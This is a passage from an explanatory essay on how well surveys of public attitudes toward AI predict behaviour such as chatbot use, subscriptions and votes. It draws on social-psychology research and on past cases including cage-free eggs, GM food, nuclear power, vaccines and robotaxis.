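| Intention, Conner and Norman's average | 0.42 | 71 |
| Intention, Sheeran's average | 0.53 | 77 |

Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do because they are already about doing something. The figure of 0.53 comes from 422 studies that Paschal Sheeran combined in 2002, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) recount in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. Prestwich et al. (2015) express the same result as intentions accounting for 28% of the variance in behaviour (the differences between people). This corresponds to the 77 matches in the table, although 28% sounds low.

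Predicting behaviour is easier than changing it. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (2006), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. The average member of that group then had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%. A campaign that changes what people say they will do about AI will therefore probably change what they do by less.

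The mismatch between intentions and behaviour comes mostly from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, between 26% and 57% of people who intended to act failed to do so, while people who did not intend to act rarely did. This evidence suggests that people's answers predict their behaviour better when they say they won't act than when they say they will.

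That rule may not hold for AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about seven in ten American adults who don't use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% think it highly likely. But while people can avoid exercise by doing nothing, avoiding AI takes effort because technology companies now put it into search engines and phones. Six in ten adults already read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. Some people who say they won't use AI will probably use it anyway.

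Intentions also predict behaviour less well as time passes. In research on condom use, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year.

### The same action, object, setting and time

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained in 1977 why so many early studies had failed to predict behaviour from attitudes. Under their principle of compatibility, an attitude predicts behaviour well only if both concern the same action, object, setting and time, at the same level of detail. For example, someone might cancel (action) a ChatGPT subscription (object) at work (setting) this month (time). Many of the studies that Wicker reviewed had compared a general attitude, such as what white Americans thought of Black Americans, with one narrow act, such as agreeing to pose for a photograph.

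The best evidence comes from eight studies in Kraus's review that varied only how specific the measured attitudes were. Attitudes to a specific behaviour had a correlation of 0.54 with that behaviour, while general attitudes to its object had a correlation of only 0.13. In the table's terms, these correlations correspond to 77 and 57 matches per 100 people.

Pew Research Center's question on concern and excitement about AI in daily life specifies an object (AI) and a vague setting (daily life), but no action that respondents might take. We should therefore expect the answers to predict little better than chance whether a particular person will cancel a subscription this month.

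General attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitude to religion and which of 100 religious activities they did. The attitude was usually a poor guide to any single activity, but its correlation with the total was between 0.61 and 0.71. Believers act on their faith in different ways, such as giving money or organising the church picnic. Similarly, a person who worries about AI might sign a petition, complain to a school or keep a child off chatbots. We can't tell from a poll which of these someone will do, but it may well indicate who will do more of them overall.

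Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have something at stake. When a university considered a compulsory final exam, researchers compared students' attitudes with whether they signed a petition against it or offered to help the campaign. The correlations between attitudes and single actions were between 0.24 and 0.42 for the students the exam would affect least, and between 0.60 and 0.74 for those it would affect most. An illustrator who expects to lose work to AI is more likely to act on an opinion about it than a retired person with the same opinion.

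### Using AI while distrusting it

AI use has grown quickly in the United States while opinion has stayed wary or worsened. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gottfried and colleagues put ChatGPT use at 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, although a change in the question makes the exact increase uncertain.

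How much opinion of AI has worsened depends on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023, when it was 40%. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was only 37% in 2021, according to SSRS (2026). That share has been steady since the summer of 2023, while ChatGPT use has more than doubled.

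These trends can't show that anyone is inconsistent, because the people who started using AI may not be the ones who turned against it. To check for inconsistency, we need data on attitudes and use from the same respondents, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center collected in its summer survey.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a positive impact on the US | Expect a negative impact | Say the government does too little to regulate AI |
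|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% | 63% |

People who expect good results from AI tend to use it more. Heavy users are three times as likely as non-users to expect good results, perhaps because optimists try AI more or because using it makes people more optimistic. But support for regulation is only weakly related to use. Heavy users are just eight percentage points less likely than non-users to say the government does too little to regulate AI.

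Worry is also common among people who use AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. In that survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

### "They use it, so they do not mean it"

Actions are usually better evidence of what people want than survey answers, but using a chatbot shows only that a person prefers having it to not having it, at today's price and under today's rules. It doesn't show whether the same person would prefer a chatbot that had passed a safety test. These figures therefore don't support the argument, which a company lobbyist might make, that people's calls for regulation are empty because their behaviour shows they are happy with AI as it is. People can use something and still sincerely want it regulated, just as most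 drivers support laws against drunk driving.

Giving up AI would also do little to prevent the harms that worry people. If a nurse stops using ChatGPT because she fears AI-enabled fraud, she loses its help and still faces the same risk. And some people have little choice, since 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI.

People may even use a product they wish did not exist. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported experiments with American college students who used TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while other students kept it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. It is unknown whether AI traps people in this way, but a student or job applicant who uses a chatbot because competitors do is in a similar position.

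The lobbyist's argument from heavy use works better against some opinions than others. If people who use AI tools every day say the tools are useless, there is good reason to doubt their answer. Daily chatbot users who support banning chatbots would lose something by the ban, so a forecast of their votes should allow that they might change their minds once the loss seems real. Requiring a safety test would take much less away from them. Heavy use is therefore some evidence against claims that the public wants to get rid of AI, but hardly any against claims that it wants rules.

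### Choosing as a consumer and as a citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff described the difference between these roles in the 1980s. He asked students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a wild California valley. Many would have gladly skied there, but almost all thought the government should not allow the resort. As consumers they considered their own holidays, and as citizens they considered what the country should do with the valley.

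Even a purely selfish person can vote for a safety rule but decline to pay for a safer product. Suppose a rule would add $2 a month to the price of every chatbot and save each person $5 a month in fraud. A user who switches alone to a safer service pays the $2 and gains almost nothing, because fraudsters go on using the others. If the rule passed, the same user would be $3 a month better off, so it makes sense to vote for it. Economists would call the reduction in fraud a public good, which people rarely pay for individually.

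A less flattering explanation is that one vote almost never decides the outcome, so voters can enjoy supporting a good cause without thinking hard about the price. If that explains most of the difference, people's purchases are a better guide to what they value than their votes, whereas the public-good explanation implies the opposite.

### Cage-free eggs

Researchers have tried to separate such explanations by comparing how people vote on egg production with which eggs they buy. In 2008, 63% of California voters backed Proposition 2, which outlawed the small cages in which most farmers kept hens. Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop*, notes that 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians were buying came from such cages. Economists call this mismatch the vote–buy gap.

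Shoppers who disliked the cages could already buy cage-free eggs. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite supermarket data in which cage-free white eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56%. The average Californian eats roughly 300 eggs a year (NC State, 2022), so switching would have cost about $25 a year. Most people who voted to make every farmer change had not paid this premium themselves.

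Differences between who voted and who buys eggs don't fully explain the gap between the vote and egg sales. About 60% of eligible Californians voted that year, so "yes" voters made up less than 40% of eligible adults, but that is still several times the market share of cage-free eggs. People who never buy eggs can't explain the rest of the gap, since WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs* cites industry research showing that 94% of American households buy them.

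*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) removed this problem by having the same people choose food and vote. Participants in a laboratory first chose a snack, with real food and real money, and some of the snacks contained eggs from caged hens. They then voted on whether to ban those snacks. The gap appeared again, because people who had just chosen a snack made with cage eggs also voted for the ban. Some participants did altered versions of the experiment, each designed to test a different explanation for the gap.

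*Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis behind the article, concludes that the data gave no strong support to any of the explanations. The published article found some support for two: that shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and that people vote for what they think is popular (a bandwagon effect). The first is also plausible outside the laboratory, since Choices' *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails* suggests that many shoppers misunderstand the label.

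Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop*, recalls the economist Glynn Tonsor calling Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate, because voters forced farmers to adopt costlier methods that shoppers had declined to pay for. Farmers can fairly complain about this, but it doesn't show that voters were insincere. Proposition 2 took effect in 2015 and egg prices in California rose, so voters who had not understood the cost in 2008 had three years to notice it before they voted on Proposition 12 in 2018. Proposition 12, a stricter law that also bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, passed, again with about 63% of the vote.

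Predicting either vote from egg purchases, or purchases from the votes, would have given badly wrong answers. The same applies to AI, although using chatbots while supporting AI rules seems less inconsistent. Californians voted to outlaw the eggs they were buying, while most proposed AI rules would leave chatbots on sale. Egg shoppers could also choose a cage-free carton from the same shelf, whereas few AI users can choose between tested and untested versions of the same chatbot, so their purchases reveal even less about their views on testing.

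### The privacy paradox

People who say they value their privacy often give away personal information for very little, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. For a 2007 paper, Patricia Norberg and colleagues asked students which personal details they would give to a company. When a market researcher asked for the details some weeks later, the students gave away far more than they had said they would. For a 2017 paper, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. The offer of a pizza made students much more likely to hand over real addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

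These experiments are better evidence than observing that worried people use the internet. Norberg's questions and requests concerned the same details, so the students did depart from what they had said. The experiments also show that a small reward or a polite request can easily outweigh a general concern.

Critics object to what people infer from such results. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that giving up one piece of data in one setting is little evidence of how much someone values privacy in general, and no evidence of whether the law should protect it. Few people can judge what a company will do with their data or refuse every request for it. Lemi Baruh and colleagues combined 166 studies in 2017 and found that people with more privacy concerns shared somewhat less information and took more precautions, but were no less likely to use social networks. There is a link between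 concern and behaviour, but it is weak, as the compatibility principle would predict.

Attitudes to AI and its use show a similar pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security. A company can predict from this that privacy worries alone will not stop many people from using its chatbot, but it can't conclude that its customers would oppose a privacy law.

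### Reported use is unreliable too

All these comparisons assume that people report their use of AI accurately. Yier Ling and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking university students about their own and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students thought that about 90% of their peers did. People often attribute to others what they are embarrassed to admit, so the gap suggests under-reporting. The gap isn't an exact measure of under-reporting, because students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI.

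Other people use AI without being sure of it. One in ten adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey did not know whether they had read an AI search summary. Estimates of use also depend on how surveys define it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults use chatbots, while 72% in the Rutgers survey had used at least one major AI tool, and 79% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer that they had used or interacted with AI in the past month.

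That last figure had fallen from 84% in the spring, although the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people and other polls show use rising. Some students and teachers may have used AI less during the summer holidays. Other respondents may have become less willing to admit using it as opinion of AI worsened, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Under-reporting of AI use can make people's behaviour look more consistent with their attitudes than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 critics of AI use it, and so do 60 of 100 enthusiasts. If 20 of the critics who use it hide this, the survey will show 40% of critics and 60% of enthusiasts using AI, and a researcher will find a link between attitude and behaviour that doesn't exist. Kraus found higher correlations between the two in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. A company that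 has records of what its customers did should use those instead.

### Which AI behaviours a poll can predict

Polls are most credible as forecasts of behaviour when the question names a specific action, the action is soon, and respondents are free to choose. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict* (2005) combines 797 studies and confirms that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel social pressure to act or find the action difficult. The ratings below are judgements that apply these findings to AI, because few researchers have checked what respondents to AI polls later did.

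| Behaviour | Best question to ask | Likely value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a subscription next month | Do you intend to renew it next month? | Good |
| Voting on a particular AI measure next week | How will you vote on this measure? | Good, if the wording matches the ballot |
| Taking part in some form of AI campaigning this year | Several questions about AI in general | Moderate |
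| Starting to use a chatbot within a year | How likely are you to start? | Weak |
| Choosing a candidate because of AI | Would you switch parties over this issue? | Weak |
| Using AI at work when the employer requires it | Any question about attitudes | Very weak |

The forecast for renewals is good because customers know the product. In one experiment, researchers let some people try several kinds of puzzle and only described the puzzles to others. The correlation between people's stated interest in the puzzles and the ones they chose to do was more than 0.5 among those who had tried them and about 0.2 among those who had only heard them described. Polls about products that few people have tried, as self-driving cars were for years, should therefore predict behaviour poorly.

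Attitudes to AI are a weak predictor of how people vote because so much else affects the choice, including party loyalty and the cost of living. A strategist who learns that 60% of voters worry about AI still knows very little about how many would change their vote over it. In a more useful survey, the strategist would tell a random half of voters where two named candidates stand on AI, ask all of them which candidate they prefer, and compare the two halves' answers. Any difference would probably shrink by election day as voters heard about many other things.

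## Comparing past surveys of new technologies with later adoption

We cannot yet check most forecasts about AI, but we can compare surveys about earlier technologies with what people later did. Companies like to cite technologies that people got used to, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Campaigners can cite nuclear power, which many people continued to oppose for decades. To learn from these examples, we need to know what pollsters asked, what choices people later had, and what changed in between.

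### IVF and Covid-19 vaccines

In 1969, when IVF was still experimental, the pollster Louis Harris found that most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978. The next month, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, and just over half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. By 2018, IVF had produced more than 8 million babies worldwide, and it now accounts for more than 2% of births in the United States.

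The two pollsters asked different questions, so their figures don't measure the exact change in opinion. Harris's question was also a poor basis for a forecast, because it was about morality, and most people never have to decide whether to use IVF, while couples who can't conceive have far more at stake. Still, opinion seems to have shifted a long way in nine years, most likely because newspapers had just shown the world a healthy IVF baby, which Harris's respondents had to imagine.

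In 2020 Pew asked large samples of Americans whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine if one were available that day. The share who said they definitely or probably would fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% in November. By early 2022 at least three-quarters of adults had received a dose. The September figure was too low as a forecast, but respondents had reason to hesitate, because no company had yet published the results of a large trial. Nearly eight in ten worried more that approval would come too fast than too slowly. In November two companies reported that their vaccines prevented about 95% of cases. Someone who said no in September and got vaccinated the following April may have applied the same standard of evidence both times.

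KFF, a health research organisation, interviewed American adults in January 2021 and went back to many of them in June. Of those who had planned to get a Covid-19 vaccine as soon as possible, 92% had done so, compared with 54% of those who had wanted to wait and see and 24% of those who had said they would refuse or get it only if required. People's answers predicted their behaviour well because the question was about one action in the next few months and the vaccine already existed. Offering only "yes" and "no" as answers would have hidden the wait-and-see group, which split almost evenly.

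A new law can make a forecast wrong even when the survey behind it was careful. In December 2020, Ipsos found that only 40% of French adults intended to get vaccinated, the lowest share among the 15 countries surveyed. In July 2021, the French government announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter restaurants and long-distance trains. Nearly a million people booked an appointment within about a day. Roughly nine in ten French adults were eventually vaccinated, but we can't tell from that figure how many had come to trust the vaccine and how many only wanted to enter places that required proof.

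### Genetically modified food in the United States

ABC News asked American adults in 2001 about genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly. Fifty-seven percent said they would be less likely to buy food labeled as GM, and 93% wanted the government to require labels. The government did not require them, and most processed food already contained GM soy or maize. In later surveys, only about a quarter of Americans believed they had ever eaten GM food, so their purchases are not evidence of whether they accepted it.

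Vermont provided a better test when it made labels compulsory in July 2016. In a 2023 paper, Aaron Adalja and colleagues examined purchase records and found that the labels had no direct effect on demand. The 57% in the ABC News poll was far too high as a forecast of the labels' effect. But sales of products voluntarily labelled "non-GMO" rose when states debated labelling laws, so some shoppers acted on their concern once publicity reminded them of it.

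Labels also seem to have softened opinion. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, estimated that Vermont's policy reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Vermont and subtracts the change in the country as a whole over the same period:

effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (US after − US before).

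The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as national news. Suppose average opposition on a five-point scale fell from 3.5 to 3.2 in Vermont and rose from 3.5 to 3.7 nationally. The estimated effect would be −0.5, although opposition in Vermont fell by only 0.3. According to New Food's *Mandatory labels help reduce genetically modified food fears*, opposition fell in Vermont while it rose nationwide, so part of the 19% comes from opposition growing elsewhere.

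A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the two surveys asked different questions. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) explains that the Vermont survey asked people how far they supported or opposed GM food, while the national one asked how concerned they were about it, and concern can rise without opposition rising. IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food* adds that Vermont's law was in force for only 27 days before a federal law replaced it, although companies kept the labels on many packages for months. The study is decent evidence that labels did not frighten people, but weaker evidence that they reassured them.

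### What European shoppers said and what they bought

Europeans were more hostile to GM food, and the European Union has required labels on it since 2004. Scoop's *European Consumers Not Tempted to GM Food* describes a survey for the European Commission in which most people did not support GM food and said they would reject it even if it had benefits such as a lower price.

Some researchers tested such refusals with real money. Times Higher Education's *Are European consumers really bothered about GM foods?* (2002) describes an experiment in Grenoble in which participants bid for food products, and reports that consumers were unlikely to care enough to avoid labelled GM food. Charles Noussair and colleagues published more mixed results in 2004. About 35% of participants refused GM food at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% did not mind it. Many people who would have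 told a pollster they would not buy GM food were therefore willing to buy it at a lower price.

The EU then paid for a project that compared shoppers' answers with what they had bought. Researchers visited supermarkets in ten countries to find products with a GM label, then looked for buyers in the records of households that scan the barcodes of everything they buy. They identified 1,220 people who had bought at least one such product between September 2006 and October 2007, and sent a questionnaire to 1,001 of them and to 2,500 people who had bought none.

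About 72% of people who bought GM-labelled food and 76% of those who did not thought gene technology in food production was bad. Among the buyers, 48% said they did not buy GM-labelled food, and 26% said they were careful never to. King's College London's *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?* (2008), the project's final report, concludes that questionnaires are not a reliable guide to what people will buy, and that Europeans buy GM food when shops offer it.

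The evidence clearly supports the conclusion about questionnaires. The claim that Europeans willingly buy GM food is much weaker, because half of the buyers did not know they had bought any. Most of the products were cheap soy oils or foods made with them, and buyers could easily miss the label, which was in small print on the back. In another Grenoble experiment, published in 2002, Noussair and colleagues found that people barely changed their bids after seeing an ordinary package that listed a GM ingredient, but lowered them sharply when the researchers showed the label enlarged on a screen.

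The King's College London project found better evidence of indifference among 1,531 staff and students at British universities who had visited North America. Of those who knew that food there often contained unlabelled GM ingredients, 71% had not tried to find out which products contained them. This sample isn't representative, and avoiding GM food on a trip takes effort. The project's partners included both EuropaBio, the biotechnology industry's association, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations.

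Shoppers rarely had much choice. The researchers found 27 GM-labelled products in the Czech Republic and 18 in the Netherlands, but one each in Germany, Poland and Sweden and none in Greece or Slovenia. British supermarkets had sold more than 1.8 million cans of clearly labelled GM tomato purée from 1996, often at a lower price than the ordinary kind, before the controversy grew and they withdrew it in 1999. Food companies elsewhere changed their recipes to avoid the label. They may have overestimated how many customers would leave, but their decision kept GM products off the shelves, so few people bought them, as the surveys had suggested.

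### Where opposition lasted

Opposition in Europe had an even larger effect on farming. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, 61% of people across the EU disagreed that GM food should be encouraged, and 23% agreed. Governments had already stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. In 2015 the EU let member states ban crops it had approved, and 17 countries did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers have since grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

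Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food in Europe kept it out of fields and off supermarket shelves, where people could see it, but not out of animal feed. European livestock eat tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it GM, and the law does not require labels on the resulting meat, milk and eggs. Answers to a survey question only about "GM food" could not have predicted this difference.

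The results of surveys on nuclear power depended heavily on when they were taken. CBS News and its partners asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants. In 1977, 69% approved and 21% disapproved. In 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 46% approved and 41% disapproved. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, 34% approved and 59% disapproved. US utilities ordered no new reactors between 1979 and the late 2000s.

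Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when most people still approved of them, as construction costs and interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A forecast of construction based on the 1977 poll would have been badly wrong. Public opposition later made the industry's position worse, especially where local officials had a veto in practice. On Long Island, the utility finished building the Shoreham plant in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, because the county and state refused to take part in evacuation planning.

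In Germany, politicians responded to public opinion more directly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, when large majorities opposed nuclear power, parliament voted to close all the country's reactors. The last three shut in April 2023. By then opinion had changed again during an energy crisis, and a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought closing them was wrong. A government that acts on a survey may still be carrying out the decision when the public no longer agrees with it.

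### Where enthusiasm overshot sales

People may also say they are likely to buy a new technology and then not buy it. In 2022, when petrol prices were very high, the American Automobile Association found that 25% of American adults were likely to choose an electric car for their next vehicle. Electric cars made up about 6% of new cars sold that year and 8% in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because some of these people won't replace their car for years and others buy used ones. But the share who said they were likely to buy electric fell to 18% by 2024, so many of those who hadn't bought an electric car were not just waiting to replace their current one. High prices and a shortage of chargers discouraged them.

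The gap between what people said and what they did was larger for green electricity. Barbara Farhar reviewed American utilities' market research in 1999 and found that about 70% of households said they would pay at least $5 a month extra for renewable power. When utilities offered it, usually only 1% or 2% signed up. Hypothetical bias explains some of this, but many customers never heard of the offer, and those who did had to make the effort to enrol.

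Companies have tried since the 1940s to work out when such answers can be trusted. Morwitz, in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, reviews 60 years of research and concludes that intentions predict sales, though imperfectly. Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta compared many earlier studies in a 2007 paper to see what made the difference. Intentions predicted purchases better

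- for existing products than for new ones
- for durable goods, such as cars, than for things people buy often
- over short periods than over long ones
- for a particular brand or model than for a whole category
- for whether people try a product than for its total sales
- when people compared several products than when they judged one alone.

The only factor on this list in favour of AAA's question about electric cars was that cars are durable. The question was about a whole category of fairly new products, which respondents judged without comparing them with alternatives and might not buy for years. A question about whether people would ever let an AI agent manage their money would do just as badly.

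Even good data on purchase intentions needs adjusting before it can be used to forecast sales. Suppose 10 of 100 people say they will buy a new device and 90 say they won't. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second buy one, there will be 15 buyers, 6 who said yes and 9 who said no. A forecast of 10 buyers would be a third too low, even though 90% of the people who said no didn't buy. Forecasters therefore use earlier products to estimate how many people in each group will buy. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also recommend asking people for the probability that they will buy rather than for a yes or no.

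For products already on sale, stated intentions to buy are most useful when combined with past sales. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combining several forecasts based on intentions produced errors about a third smaller than projecting from past sales alone. But asking people about their intentions can change their behaviour. In a 1993 paper, Morwitz and colleagues reported that 3.3% of households asked about buying a car bought one in the next six months, compared with 2.4% of households not asked. A company that checks its forecast only against the customers it surveyed may therefore overestimate sales to everyone else.

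### Self-driving cars

AAA has also asked Americans for a decade whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Fortune (2017) put the share at 78%, unchanged from the year before. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that it then fell to 63% and rose back to 73% in 2018, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in January 2025 about six in ten drivers were afraid and 13% would trust the car. That survey covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise in 2023 was real, but the two-point fall in 2024 could be chance.

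Paid robotaxi rides have meanwhile grown fast. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, although growth since the spring had been modest (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

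Waymo's ridership does not yet show that surveys reporting fear of driverless cars were wrong. Even if a different person had taken each of its 400,000 weekly rides, those people would be about 0.15% of American adults. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. That 7% represents about 19 million people, more than enough to keep a small fleet busy even if no one else rides. It is unclear whether Waymo is now short of cars or of passengers. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, its California cars drove 18% more miles while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that a pause in freeway service may have caused disruption.

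Los Angeles is more informative, because people there can order a robotaxi. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May. In the past year, 5% had used a driverless service and 28% had used Uber, Lyft or similar. Only 9% thought driverless cars were safe from crashes. Trust and use are both low for now, but they may change quickly because Waymo's service is still new and does not cover the whole county.

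People compare a robotaxi with the alternative, but the fear surveys didn't measure that comparison. AAA asked about fear without offering an alternative. Of the Los Angeles respondents, 23% thought driverless cars were safe from harassment or crime, while 17% thought rides with a driver were. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman going home late at night may accept a car she doesn't fully trust because she trusts an unknown driver less.

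Experience may also reduce fear. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people who were already comfortable are more likely to have tried it. The same figures imply that about 30% of comfortable adults have taken a ride, compared with 3% of the rest. A single survey can't separate the effect of riding from differences in who chose to ride. To do that, researchers would have to give free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers, then ask everyone again.

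National opinion of driverless cars has not clearly improved as they have spread. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers with some knowledge of the technology became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, though more comfortable with automated trains and subways. That conflicts with AAA's own measure of fear, which was lower in 2025 than in 2018, but the samples and questions differ. Since most Americans have never ridden in a robotaxi, both trends probably reflect news coverage more than experience.

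### The cases by direction of error

| Direction of error | Case | What people said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too negative | IVF, US | Most thought it against God's will (1969) | Over 8 million babies worldwide by 2018 |
| Too negative | Covid-19 vaccine, France | 40% intended to have it (2020) | About 90% of adults did, after the health pass |
| Too negative | GM labels, US | 57% less likely to buy labelled food (2001) | No direct effect on demand in Vermont (2016) |
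| Small | Covid-19 vaccine, US | Planned to have it as soon as possible (January 2021) | 92% had done so by June |
| Small | GM crops, EU | 61% against encouraging GM food (2010) | Hardly any cultivation |
| Small | Nuclear power, US | 59% against more plants (1986) | No new orders for about 20 years |
| Too positive | Nuclear power, US | 69% for more plants (1977) | Almost no new orders for 30 years |
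| Too positive | Electric cars, US | 25% likely to buy one next (2022) | 8% of new cars in 2024 |
| Too positive | Green electricity, US | About 70% would pay extra (1990s) | 1–2% signed up |
| Too early to tell | Robotaxis, US | About 60% of drivers afraid (2025) | 5% of adults had ridden in one by 2026 |

Counting the table's rows would not show how often surveys predict adoption, because memorable cases are more likely to be included. People remember IVF because opinion changed so dramatically, and GM crops because the fight was so bitter. They rarely write about the many products that were mildly popular both in surveys and once on sale. Calestous Juma's 2016 book on resistance to innovation describes opposition to coffee, margarine, electricity and recorded music, all now ordinary. An opposite list could include leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide, which people adopted with little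 opposition and governments later banned.

Suppose majorities once feared 40 technologies, of which 10 became popular and the other 30 failed, stayed controversial or were tightly restricted. An author looking for fears that faded would find ten examples, and a reader might conclude that such fears always fade, when they faded in only a quarter of cases. A fair test would select every technology in a long-running survey before anyone knew how it turned out, and follow all of them. No such study seems to exist, so we can't say from past cases how often technologies that most people feared later became popular.

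The table includes two polls on nuclear power, taken nine years apart, with opposite results, so a writer could support either side by choosing one of them. "What happened" is also open to interpretation. A writer could call GM food a success because livestock eat it everywhere, or a failure because European shops avoid it.

Experience can also make people less tolerant of a technology. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, with up to eight sonic booms a day for about six months, to find out whether residents could get used to them. NORC interviewed nearly 3,000 people three times. More than 90% said early on that they could live with the booms, but only 73% said so by the end, which suggests that residents had at first underestimated the problem. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land.

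Widespread adoption doesn't prove that early caution was wrong. If people refuse an untested vaccine but take it after companies test it, the testing may be what made it acceptable. Someone who argues that we can ignore fears about AI because people feared vaccines in 2020 and then took them is leaving out the trials. The analogy supports demands for AI safety tests at least as well as it supports arguments against them.

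It is hard to show that safeguards led people to accept a particular technology, because we rarely see the same technology without them. IVF offers the closest comparison. Britain set up a regulator to license clinics and limited research on embryos to 14 days after fertilisation, while the United States left far more to doctors and clinics. IVF became common in both countries, so strict rules evidently were not needed for people to accept it, and they did not stop it from spreading.

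### How AI compares

Some features of a technology made surveys about it more accurate, and AI has a mixed record on them.

| Feature | Surveys did better when | Surveys did worse when | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People knew the product | They had to imagine it | Good for chatbots, poor for more advanced systems |
| Time | The action was weeks or months away | It was years away | Poor, because products change within months |
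| Choice | People decided for themselves | Laws, employers or suppliers decided | Mixed, since many jobs require AI |
| Visibility | People knew what they were choosing | They did not notice it | Good for a chatbot, poor for AI inside other products |
| Alternatives | The question named them | It asked about one thing alone | Usually poor |

A government can therefore learn very little from asking people whether they will accept AI doctors in 2035. Like Harris's respondents in 1969, they have to guess how good the technology will be, what will go wrong first and who will be checking it. Their answers are still evidence of what they want now, including how much proof they would want before trusting such a system.

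Many users don't notice the AI features in search engines and office software, just as many Americans don't notice the GM ingredients in their food. The Vermont evidence suggests that mandatory labels on AI-generated content would not by themselves deter most people.

Data centres are more like nuclear reactors than chatbots are. They need land, power and usually a permit, and residents can see them and organise against them. Opposition to nuclear plants and GM crops mattered most where a county, national government or supermarket chain could refuse them, and local governments can often refuse data centres. The rise in opposition to local data centres that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 is therefore a more serious warning to a developer than a similar rise in general worry about AI would be to a chatbot company.

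## Comparing polls with binding votes

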